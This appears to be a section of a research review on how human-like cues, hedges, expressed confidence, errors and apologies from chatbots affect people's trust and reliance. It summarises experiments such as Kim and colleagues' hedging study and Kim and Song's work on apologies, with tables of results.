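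The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each choice, they saw an answer labeled as ChatGPT's and could switch to it. These answers actually came from earlier participants and were right 62% of the time, about as often as people's own first choices. When the answer they saw differed from their own, people switched 58% of the time.

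Colombatto and colleagues found that people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often. An extra 10 points on a 100-point scale was associated with switching to its advice about 3 percentage points more often. People who credited it with more capacity for experience took its advice slightly less often. The study also found strong evidence against the idea that people who think ChatGPT is conscious follow its advice more.

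People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take more of its advice. A survey alone would have suggested that seeing consciousness in a machine makes people more willing to rely on it.

These results better fit the argument that a chatbot gains authority by seeming competent than the argument that people come to believe it as they would a person. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, which could explain why attributing experience to ChatGPT counted against it. This resembles the displacement argument, in which human qualities make people less likely to presume that a machine is objective. But the effect was weak, and it might reverse for advice about relationships, where an adviser with feelings could seem more helpful. The researchers also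 measured beliefs about ChatGPT without changing its manner, so the experiment cannot show how human-like cues affect trust.

Participants were almost as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice. Each question had only two options, so every switch either corrected a mistake or created one. People switched on about 22% of all questions, but their accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%, so nearly half of the switches must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Judging from the averages, when the advice conflicted with their own choice, they accepted about 60% of right advice and 57% of wrong advice. They had little basis for telling the two apart, because the advice was only the name of a country. Colombatto and colleagues did not analyse right and wrong advice separately, but people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence probably accepted more of its errors as well as its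 correct answers.

Of the five groups of results, only Yazan and colleagues' show how a human-like cue affected the acceptance of wrong answers.

| Study | Cue or belief | What participants did | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Believing Anthropomorphism* | Voice and "I" | Rated accuracy, risk and trust | None |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm tone | Chose an answer | Half, analysed separately |
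| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth, competence and empathy | Rated trust | Not recorded |
| Byeon and colleagues | Personality | Rated credibility | None added on purpose |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Belief in intelligence and consciousness | Kept or switched an answer | About 38%, not analysed separately |

### Why people who see a chatbot as human-like also trust it

In the 2024 experiment on voice and "I", participants did not trust the system more when it spoke or used "I". Those who found it more human-like did trust it more. Each extra point on the human-likeness score went with about 30% higher odds of a higher trust rating, but this correlation does not show that designers can raise trust by making a chatbot more human-like.

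The correlation could have arisen in several other ways. Participants gave both ratings after seeing all 20 answers, so people impressed by the answers may have called the system human-like for that reason. Some of their comments support this. When Cohn and colleagues asked whether the system seemed like a real person, participants who gave it high human-likeness ratings were more likely to mention the quality of its answers. One participant said yes because the information was accurate.

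The two ratings also overlap, because the human-likeness score included competence. People who think a system is competent will usually call it trustworthy, whether or not it seems human. Some people may also rate anything to do with AI generously.

Experience outside the experiment may matter too. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who more often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT. The way others describe AI can also change what people attribute to it, according to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025). A system could therefore seem more human-like to some people than to others even if its manner were the same for everyone.

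Random assignment deals with these problems because chance, not attitude, decides who hears a voice or reads "I". But the two cues were a weak test of whether seeming human raises trust. The word "I" did not make the system seem more human-like, so it could not be used to test the effect of human-likeness on trust. The voice made the system seem only slightly more human-like. Even if the correlation between human-likeness and trust were entirely causal, the voice would have raised the odds of a higher trust rating by at most about 20%, which an experiment of this size could miss. Human-likeness may therefore affect trust, but the correlation is a poor guide to what any particular cue will do.

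Stronger combinations of cues can raise trust. Cohn and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, "Iris", a gender and a recorded human voice than when it drove itself without them. The experiment tested the three cues together, so it does not show which one mattered. Trusting a car to drive is also different from believing what a chatbot says. Among Cohn and colleagues' own participants, Baby Boomers found the system more human-like than average but rated its answers as less accurate.

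Human-like cues may also affect how much people say they trust an agent more than how they behave. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier research that found this difference, and in which behaviour depended more on how accurate the agent's advice was.

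## What hedging and expressed confidence do to reliance

A hedge can give a clue to whether an answer is right, unlike a synthetic voice or a cheerful tone. So when people accept hedged answers less often, it may be because they take the hedge as a warning, not because the chatbot seems more human. Whether this helps them depends on which answers are hedged. Researchers have tried hedging answers at random, only when the answers were wrong, and whenever the model was uncertain.

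### Hedges placed at random on medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional search engine, "AI system A". Four of the eight answers were wrong.

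One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems like"). The answers were otherwise identical, and everyone could use search engines or any other source. Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

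| Group | Same answer as the system | Correct overall | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The estimates come from separate statistical models, so the columns do not average exactly. First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the system and significantly raised the share of correct answers. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same directions, but these were not significant.

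The last two columns come from an exploratory analysis, which suggests that the gain came almost entirely from people accepting fewer of the system's wrong answers. They accepted 67% of wrong answers without hedges and 52% with first-person hedges, while accepting right answers about equally often in both cases. Discernment rose from about 22 percentage points to 38. People still overrelied on the system considerably, since those who never saw its wrong answers gave the same wrong answer only 35% of the time.

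Random hedges probably helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones because participants could check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A search may expose a wrong answer and will often confirm a right one, in which case the needless hedge takes up the user's time but doesn't reduce their accuracy.

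The benefit of hedging also depended on how often the system was wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge on a right answer lowered people's accuracy by about 4 percentage points (from 93% to 89%), while a hedge on a wrong answer raised it by about 8 (from 44% to 52%). At those rates, hedging at random helps only if the system is right less than roughly 70% of the time. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by 12 points on right answers and raised it by 15 on wrong ones, which puts the threshold at about 57%. Kim and colleagues' system was right 50% of the time, below both thresholds, but a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would probably make its users less accurate by hedging at random.

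### Whether a hedge works by making the system seem human

People relied on Kim and colleagues' system less when it hedged, but they did not see it as more human. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, it scored 3.07 without hedges, 3.00 with first-person hedges and 3.13 with impersonal ones, with no significant differences. If hedges worked as the displacement argument suggests, by leading people to judge a machine as they would a person, they should have made the system seem more human.

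A simpler explanation is that they took the hedge as information about the answer. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system could not answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting sources. Few suggested motives such as wanting to appear human or avoid liability. A meter reading "low confidence" could convey the same information.

The humanising explanation could still be right, because people can respond socially to a machine without being aware of it, as Nass and Moon argued, and a questionnaire might therefore miss the effect. The other support for this explanation, that first-person hedges seemed to work better than impersonal ones although both expressed doubt, is weaker than it looks. When Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly. Within each group, the impersonal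 hedge significantly reduced agreement with the answer it introduced (from 84.7% to 70.9%), while the first-person hedge did not (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

The wording did affect what people thought caused the doubt. About 21% of those who saw "I'm not sure" attributed it to the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw "It's not clear". The second group more often blamed the evidence or the difficulty of the question. "I" may therefore matter because it shows whose doubt it is, rather than because it makes the speaker seem like a person. This would also fit Cohn and colleagues' finding that "I" had little effect in "Here's what I found", which expresses no doubt.

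### How much doubt people read into a phrase

Kim and colleagues used only strong expressions of doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They collected phrases that language models had produced and showed 106 openings to 25 people. Each opening began a reply from an AI agent called Marvin to a hard trivia question about a capital city. Participants saw only the opening, not the answer, and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

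| Opening of the reply | People who would rely on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

With 25 people, each person counts for 4 percentage points, so small differences mean little. "I am not confident, maybe it's" scored 0% and "I'm not confident, maybe it's" scored 20%, though they differ only by a contraction. The overall range is far too wide for this kind of noise to explain.

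The gap is also far wider than the effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where hedges lowered agreement by a few points. Zhou and colleagues' participants had only Marvin's hedges to judge by, and they could look up the answer without penalty. Kim and colleagues' participants read a full answer with reasons and links, which could persuade them despite the hedge. Zhou and colleagues' percentages are therefore best read as a measure of what the phrases mean to people, not of how often people would accept a real chatbot's answer.

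When a response opened with no marker of confidence, as in "The answer is", people relied on it 86% of the time, nearly as often as when it expressed certainty (89%). People seem to treat a plain statement as a confident one, so a chatbot that rarely hedges sounds sure of almost everything.

In the study's second part, three new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds, saw Marvin's full answers and were told after each round whether they had made the correct choice. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. When Marvin expressed confidence only in right answers and doubt only in wrong ones, people soon learned to follow those expressions and made the correct choice 97% of the time.

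For the other two groups, Marvin expressed the wrong level of confidence in five answers in the first 20 rounds. One group saw wrong answers stated confidently, and the other saw right answers hedged. Marvin's phrases were accurate for the remaining 30 rounds. In those rounds, people who had seen the needless hedges recovered fully and chose correctly 98% of the time, compared with 86% for people who had seen the confident errors. The group that had seen confident errors also relied on hedged answers somewhat more than expected, as if they had stopped taking Marvin's phrases at face value. Early overconfidence hurt people's later choices more than early doubt did, at least in this game. Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-performing fifth of players to remove people who weren't trying, so ordinary users may learn less well.

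### The same phrase from a different system

The same phrase does not always have the same effect on reliance. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a similar game, again without showing the answers, in three experiments with 50 people each. The scoring made relying on the agent worthwhile only if the agent's answer was more likely right than wrong.

In one experiment, each person played with two agents. Both used moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one otherwise sounded certain and the other doubtful. People relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when the confident agent used them and 57% when the doubtful one did. People apparently judge a phrase like "I'm pretty sure" by comparing it with how confident the speaker usually sounds.

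The evidence for this 5-point difference is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. Only 50 people took part, but the statistical test had 1,998 degrees of freedom, apparently because it counted 1,000 resampled averages for each agent as separate observations. This can make a very small difference look highly significant. The paper's other comparisons were tested in much the same way.

Another experiment kept the phrases the same and varied the subject of the questions. People relied on moderately confident phrases about 59% of the time for mathematics and algebra, and 50% to 53% of the time for philosophy, religion and law. They also relied more on phrases that clearly expressed doubt in the mathematical subjects (12% to 15% of the time, compared with 6% to 7% in the others). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of AI as a machine that is good at calculating. If so, people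 still apply the machine heuristic to a system that talks and hedges, and it leads them to give less weight to the system's hedges on tasks they associate with machines. But the experiment had no human adviser for comparison, and participants may have relied on the agent more for mathematics because they found those questions harder.

The remaining experiment added greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to half of one agent's replies. The greetings made the agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than 2 percentage points on average. People who thought the greetings made the agent more competent relied on it far more than those who didn't, but this is a correlation, like the one between human-likeness and trust in Cohn and colleagues' experiment. Of the three changes, adding greetings had the smallest effect on how people responded to the same expression of doubt.

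### What people infer when a chatbot does not hedge

Calibration is the match between expressed confidence and how often an answer is right. It can fail because a model's internal confidence doesn't match its accuracy, or because that confidence is accurate but the model's answers don't convey it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examined the second failure by comparing the model's internal confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them.

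UC Irvine (2025) describes research that measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between what models know and what people think the models know. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well models and people can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

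Length can therefore work like an expression of confidence, though a chatbot's maker may not intend it to. Like fluency, length is a better sign of knowledge in a person than in a chatbot. Length may also partly explain why people in Byeon and colleagues' experiment found the conscientious chatbot's longer answers more credible.

Steyvers and colleagues then considered what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. In a further experiment, people had rated answers with several types of explanation, and the researchers selected the ratings for the type that matched how confident the model was. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, although readers' confidence generally remained less well calibrated than the models' own. Readers can thus use wording to tell good answers from bad ones when it reflects the model's confidence. Because the researchers selected the ratings afterwards,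 the result does not show how people would respond over time to a chatbot that worded its answers this way.

### Whether models' hedges match their confidence

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models can use words like "perhaps" to show how confident they are. They studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They judged each model by its own usage, because a model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative if it always used the word at the same level of confidence.

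They first estimated how confident a model was in a sentence by asking the model the same question several more times and calculating the share of new responses that did not contradict the sentence. For example, if 2 out of 10 new responses contradicted the sentence, the estimated confidence was 80%. They then averaged these estimates over all the sentences in which the model had used a given phrase.

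Average confidence differed little from phrase to phrase. For GPT-5, the typical spread of these averages was 16% of their mean, so if its phrases averaged 80% confidence, most would lie within about 13 points of that. Phrases also shifted in meaning between tasks. For every model, the averages from one set of questions predicted its confidence less accurately on another set than on new questions of the same kind.

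Models ranked their phrases fairly consistently, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user can therefore learn much less from which hedge a model chooses than from whether it hedges. But participants in Zhou and colleagues' study drew much finer distinctions, relying on "It is likely" almost three times as often as on "It is probable".

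Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge when they were uncertain. Without that instruction, models hedge less. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier research that found models favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing doubt. Training may be partly responsible. Developers train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, often with a reward model that learns to predict those choices. Zhou and colleagues found that one such reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human choices used to train it, hedges appeared slightly more often in the answers people rejected.

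Kim and colleagues found a similar dislike of hedges. People who saw first-person hedges gave more correct answers but were less willing to use the system again. If developers follow these preferences, they will tend to remove hedges that help users avoid errors.

### A worked example with well-placed and badly placed hedges

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared hedges placed only on errors with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which pieces to place but can't see the AI's board. An instruction such as "the pink piece" may fit several pieces, so the AI can easily pick the wrong one.

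The researchers showed recorded moves to 210 people in the UK, who said whether they would accept each move or intervene, for instance by asking the AI to check. With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 79% of right moves and 78% of wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between them. When the messages also described the chosen piece precisely, participants still accepted 79% of right moves but only 57% of wrong ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from the fuller description, without any hedging.

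A third group saw the same descriptions after the researchers had added hedges to 36 wrong moves and no right ones. Acceptance of those errors fell significantly, from 59% to 34%, and people accepted right moves nearly as often as before. But only someone who already knows which moves are wrong can place hedges this way.

For a fourth group, the hedges followed the uncertainty of the model, GPT-4.1, and appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. The table shows the effect on a person who judges all 42 moves.

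| Hedged moves | Accepted without the hedge | Accepted with it | Change in accepted moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 wrong | 57% | 41% | About 5 fewer |
| 13 right | 87% | 49% | About 5 fewer |

Hedges accompanied more than twice as many wrong moves as right ones, yet they reduced the number of right moves people accepted by about as much as the number of wrong ones. This happened because acceptance fell by about 37 percentage points for the right moves and only 16 for the wrong ones. People were already suspicious of many wrong moves because the description didn't match the instruction, but they had little reason to doubt the right moves until the hedge appeared.

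These figures illustrate how misplaced hedges can do harm but do not establish how much. The 16-point fall was not significant (p = .22), and Poelitz and colleagues reported no separate test of the 37-point fall. Rejecting a correct move may also do little harm if the person only asks the AI to confirm it.

The model's uncertainty was also a very poor guide to which of these moves were wrong. Of the moves it hedged on, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves in the puzzles used for the study. Hedging at random would have flagged errors nearly as often. Across the full set of recordings, the model's uncertainty separated right moves from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

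Kim and colleagues' hedges were also random, but they made people more accurate, probably because participants could search the web when a hedge made them doubtful. The people judging the puzzle could not look at the board. A badly placed hedge may do little harm to someone who can easily verify the answer, but more to someone who can only guess. The gain in accuracy from first-person hedges in Kim's experiment was significant, although Poelitz and colleagues describe the experiment as finding no gain.

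### Scores and questions in place of hedges

A chatbot can also show its uncertainty as a number. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted Kim and colleagues' task for 192 people, again with eight medical questions and four wrong answers. All four groups read the same answer text. One group saw no uncertainty scores, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw the uncertain words shaded in red.

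None of these displays significantly reduced how often people agreed with the system. Shading individual words increased agreement to 73%, compared with 67% without scores. The increase did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Scores for reasoning steps left agreement unchanged but made people check answers less. Those who saw these scores opened the linked sources for 32% of the answers, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and also searched the web less often. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

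Users may take a detailed display as a sign that the system has already checked its answer, whereas "I'm not sure" leaves the checking to them. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly think the reasoning diagram let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. This would help if the scores were accurate, but the researchers note that models are often overconfident even when wrong.

The two experiments don't show that doubt affects reliance only when a machine expresses it in human language, because the amount of doubt differed along with its form. Kim and colleagues attached strong doubt to half the answers at random, while Villavicencio and colleagues displayed the model's own confidence estimates, which were sometimes low for wrong answers.

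A chatbot can ask a question before answering instead of expressing doubt about its answer, but this seems to make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. These people spent less time on its recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including some that broke a requirement the user had been given. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

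People were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked them about. A question, like a hedge, shows that the assistant lacks information, but answering it can make the user feel that the matter is settled. The assistant also used the answers in its recommendations, so the better fit may have reassured people as much as the questions did.

### Doubt about the answer or about the system

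In Kim and colleagues' study, a hedge mostly made people doubt the answer that contained it. The groups that saw hedges agreed with 80% to 85% of the unhedged answers, compared with 81% in the group that saw no hedges, and were about as confident in them. Hedges also did not significantly change ratings of the system's ability, honesty and good intentions. If people start out expecting a machine to be almost perfect, one hedge should make them warier of everything it tells them afterwards, but these results give little sign of that.

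First-person hedges may have affected more than the answers that contained them. They lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal hedges did not lower it. People who saw first-person hedges also accepted 56% of the system's unhedged errors, compared with 67% among people who saw impersonal hedges or none. Kim and colleagues did not test this difference in accepted errors, so it may be due to chance. But it fits their finding that "I'm not sure" led more people to blame the system itself.

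Constant hedging seems to damage a system's reputation. In *REL-A.I.*, people rated the doubtful agent's competence at 2.45 out of 5 and the confident agent's at 3.35. Only 40% wanted to work with the doubtful agent again, compared with 74% for the confident one. Yet the same people relied more on the moderately confident phrase "I'm pretty sure" when the doubtful agent used it than when the confident one did.

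This contrast could make unhedged errors more dangerous, because users may take a missing hedge as a sign that the answer is safe. Poelitz and colleagues' results are inconclusive on this point. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%. The researchers reported no test of that rise, and found no significant difference in acceptance between this group and the group that saw descriptions without hedges. When the hedges appeared only on errors, acceptance of unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%, again without a separate test.

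A warning about the system as a whole has a broader effect on trust than a hedge on one answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information, such warnings lowered trust in language models on every measure. Hedges mainly make people less likely to accept the answers they accompany, but frequent or first-person hedges also lower people's opinion of the system. None of these experiments measured whether hedges change what people believe about machines in general.

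## What errors and apologies do to trust

Unlike a hedge, an apology comes after an error that the user has usually already noticed, so what looks like an effect of the apology may be an effect of the error. Machines that make mistakes but neither talk nor apologise are therefore a useful place to start.

### When people see a machine make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 people in total. In the first, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, using information such as test scores and essay quality. Before the main task, some saw how a statistical model's predictions for 15 students had turned out, some saw how their own had, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's predictions for ten more students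 or on their own.

The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of the people who saw both the model's results and the human results, 83% saw the model do better. This 83% were also less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its results, although in one study the difference was not significant.

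The effect was only partial. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants who expected the model to make perfect predictions more often than they would. Of these, 63% chose the model if they had not seen its results and 55% if they had.

The same study shows how people's expectations changed. The table compares people who had seen no results with people who had seen the relevant forecaster's results. Confidence is on a five-point scale, and the last three columns give the number of states, out of 50, that the forecaster would rank exactly right.

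| Forecaster | Confidence, no results seen | Confidence, results seen | Expected, no results seen | Expected, results seen | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 3.75 | 3.34 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| The participant | 2.92 | 2.78 | 17 | 8 | 2 |

People who had seen results expected about half as many exact answers as those who had not, both from the model and from themselves, so they had noticed their own errors as well as the model's. But only their confidence in the model fell significantly. This partly fits the perfect automation schema, since people expected much more of the model than of themselves, though they expected it to get only about 60% of the states exactly right.

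People may also forgive their own mistakes more easily than anyone else's. In the only study where the alternative was another person's predictions, confidence in that person fell from 3.11 to 2.79 after participants saw the results. Confidence in the model fell slightly more, from 3.30 to 2.86. Comparing the model with another person is more relevant to chatbots than comparing it with oneself, because the question is whether people forgive a human-like adviser more than a plain one.

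Later research limits the finding in other ways. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users have something like this control because they can ask for a revised answer. Some reluctance to use algorithms is also unrelated to errors. Logg and colleagues cite research in which people relied on friends more than on algorithms to recommend books, films and jokes.

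A single mistake can lower trust. In one experiment in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, 294 people received several rounds of financial advice, and some received one inaccurate piece of advice in the second round. Their trust, satisfaction and intention to rely on the advice fell compared with people whose advice stayed accurate. They noticed the error, rating that round's accuracy at 2.28, against 5.29 in the other group. A fluent chatbot may make many errors that its users never notice, and those errors cannot lower trust in this way.

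### Whether a human-like adviser keeps trust for longer

People who expect a human-like adviser to be fallible might trust it less at first but also lose less trust in it after each error. In the three experiments of *Almost Human*, de Visser and colleagues examined how quickly participants lost trust in a computer, an avatar or a human whose advice gradually became less reliable.

De Visser and colleagues found that trust in more human-like advisers fell less as the advice got worse, and that greater uncertainty increased this difference. The differences largely disappeared when the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, possibly because these attempts helped the computer adviser most. If so, a machine that apologises might keep people's trust about as well as one that looks human.

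Trust that falls slowly is not necessarily better justified. In a hypothetical example, a plain machine and a human-like one each give 48 answers in four blocks, and both become less reliable in the same way.

| Block of 12 answers | Right answers | Accepted from the plain machine | Accepted from the human-like machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 90% | 80% |
| Second | 8 | 70% | 70% |
| Third | 6 | 50% | 60% |
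| Fourth | 0 | 20% | 40% |

If users accept right and wrong answers equally often within each block, they accept about 11 wrong answers from the human-like machine and 8 from the plain one. They also accept slightly fewer right answers from the human-like machine (18.8 versus 19.4). Both differences arise because users are more cautious with the human-like machine while it is reliable and less cautious after it becomes unreliable.

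The slower fall in trust would help if the machine recovered. If all 12 answers in the last block were right, users would accept about 24 right answers from the human-like machine and 22 from the plain one, while the number of wrong answers they accepted would differ by less than one. In de Visser and colleagues' experiments, the advice only got worse, so the participants with the most resilient trust kept trusting an adviser that deserved it less.

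This resilience may not be a reliable effect. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, repeated the experiment with a different task. They asked 60 people to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. Participants guessed alone, saw the recommendation, rated their trust and then made a final choice. The share of correct recommendations fell in stages from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently for different advisers, but they found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. With only 60 people, they could have missed a modest effect, and learning vocabulary may differ from the original task.

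A human-like manner can also increase trust from the start. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, a warm, informal, friend-like chatbot built more trust than a formal, servant-like one and lost less of it after failures. If reliance follows trust, people would accept more of the friend-like chatbot's errors, both before and after they notice the first one.

### Who the machine blames

An apology can blame the machine or something else. Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, tested both kinds of apology with 193 people who played a stock market game with advice from an AI agent, which was either human-like or machine-like. Participants made 40 investment choices in five rounds, so the researchers could follow trust as it grew, broke and recovered.

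The human-like agent regained more trust by blaming itself than by blaming an outside cause, and the reverse was true of the machine-like agent. This may be because people judge a human-like agent partly on its honesty, so taking responsibility counts in its favour. They may care mainly whether a machine-like agent works. Blaming an outside cause implies that it still does, which would protect the belief that machines are accurate, while admitting an internal fault would weaken that belief.

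*I believe AI can learn from the error or can it not* (2023), a follow-up with 150 people and the same kind of game, again found that trust fell less when the agent blamed an outside cause than when it blamed itself. Trust also fell less when the experiment presented an AI's abilities as improvable. It recovered most when the experiment presented them as fixed and the agent blamed an outside cause. This makes sense, because an internal fault in a machine that can't learn is permanent.

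A health experiment found nearly the opposite of Kim and Song's result. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) showed 512 people in China a conversation in which an AI doctor gave dubious advice about fish oil. The doctor then blamed either itself, for retrieving inaccurate information, or the user, for providing too little. Half saw a doctor with human-like features, and half saw an ordinary ChatGPT window. The table shows their trust afterwards on a seven-point scale.

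| Appearance | Blamed itself | Blamed the user |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like doctor | 4.01 | 4.06 |
| Ordinary chat window | 3.96 | 3.49 |

Whom the human-like doctor blamed made almost no difference to people's trust. The interaction comes almost entirely from the plain chatbot, which people trusted less when it blamed the user. The two experiments may disagree because they used "outside cause" to mean different things. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) describes Kim and Song's machine-like agent as deflecting blame to the environment. People may accept that a market was unpredictable but resent a machine that blames them for the mistake.

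Chen and colleagues explain their result by saying that people apply a "human heuristic" to the human-like doctor and a machine heuristic to the plain one. But they did not measure either belief. They also use "machine heuristic" to mean an expectation that technical tools should take responsibility and correct themselves, which is quite different from assuming that a machine is accurate and objective.

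Average trust was 5.35 at the start, 3.19 after the error and 3.88 after the attempt at repair, so people regained about a third of the trust they had lost. Because every participant saw some attempt at repair, it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the doctor's account of the error and how much from seeing it respond at all.

Another experiment, *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021), better separated the effects of regret and explanation. After an error, an intelligent agent expressed regret, explained what had happened, did both or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the agent expressed regret, and recovered more when it also gave an explanation. This fits better with the idea that people apply social expectations to machines than with the idea that they judge them purely as instruments, because an expression of regret gives no information about whether the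 fault will recur.

### Which apologies people prefer

Ashktorab and colleagues showed 162 people three conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user called Alice objected. In one, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who had said she liked solving problems and working in teams. In another, it cited an article on mindfulness that didn't exist. In the third, it gave the wrong time for a booking because of a time zone.

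For each mistake, participants chose one apology from each pair they were shown. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added the cause, and an empathic one acknowledged how the mistake might have affected Alice. All three came with the same correction.

| Mistake | Order of preference | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic ahead of both others |
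| Invented reference | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |

Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and empathic apologies to rote ones. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation. But in the bias conversation, the chatbot attributed its suggestion to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants saw this as an excuse. Of those who chose a rote apology, 61% gave its brevity as a reason.

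These preferences between apologies do not show how any apology affects reliance. Ashktorab and colleagues also did not test a chatbot that corrected itself without apologising, so we cannot tell whether people would have preferred that.

People in the study said whether they would trust the chatbot to be right next time, but they answered for each kind of mistake, not for each apology. They were more willing to trust it after the wrong booking time than after the biased suggestion or the invented reference. Yet the three mistakes did not differ significantly in how angry people said they would be or whether they would stop using the chatbot. A wrong time has an ordinary explanation, but an invented article may make people wonder what else the chatbot has made up. One participant wrote that making up an article was "a major problem", unlike mixing up a time zone.

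Participants did not have to see the chatbot as a person to prefer a human-like apology. In about two thirds of their explanations of how human-like they thought chatbots were, they stressed that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions. People who saw chatbots as having less agency were more likely to prefer the empathic apology, and so were people who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots. This suggests that people liked the apology for different reasons.

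### When the mistakes continue

Most of these experiments include one error, or one period of errors, and one attempt at repair. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, who study human–robot interaction at the University of Michigan, examined what happens when the errors continue. In an earlier experiment, which their university's School of Information describes in *Robots who goof*, a person checked the work of a robot that loaded boxes and sometimes picked the wrong one. The robot then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. Explanations did most to restore belief in the robot's integrity, and worked even better when the robot looked human-like.

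*When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that when Esterwood and Robert tested the same four responses over several mistakes, none restored trust to its original level. The paper adds that the robot may have made its next mistake before trust had time to recover. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that how well such repairs work also depends on people's individual attitudes.

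People were probably right not to trust the robot fully again, since a robot that keeps loading the wrong boxes has not improved, whatever it says. When people keep seeing errors like this, an apology can restore only some of their trust.

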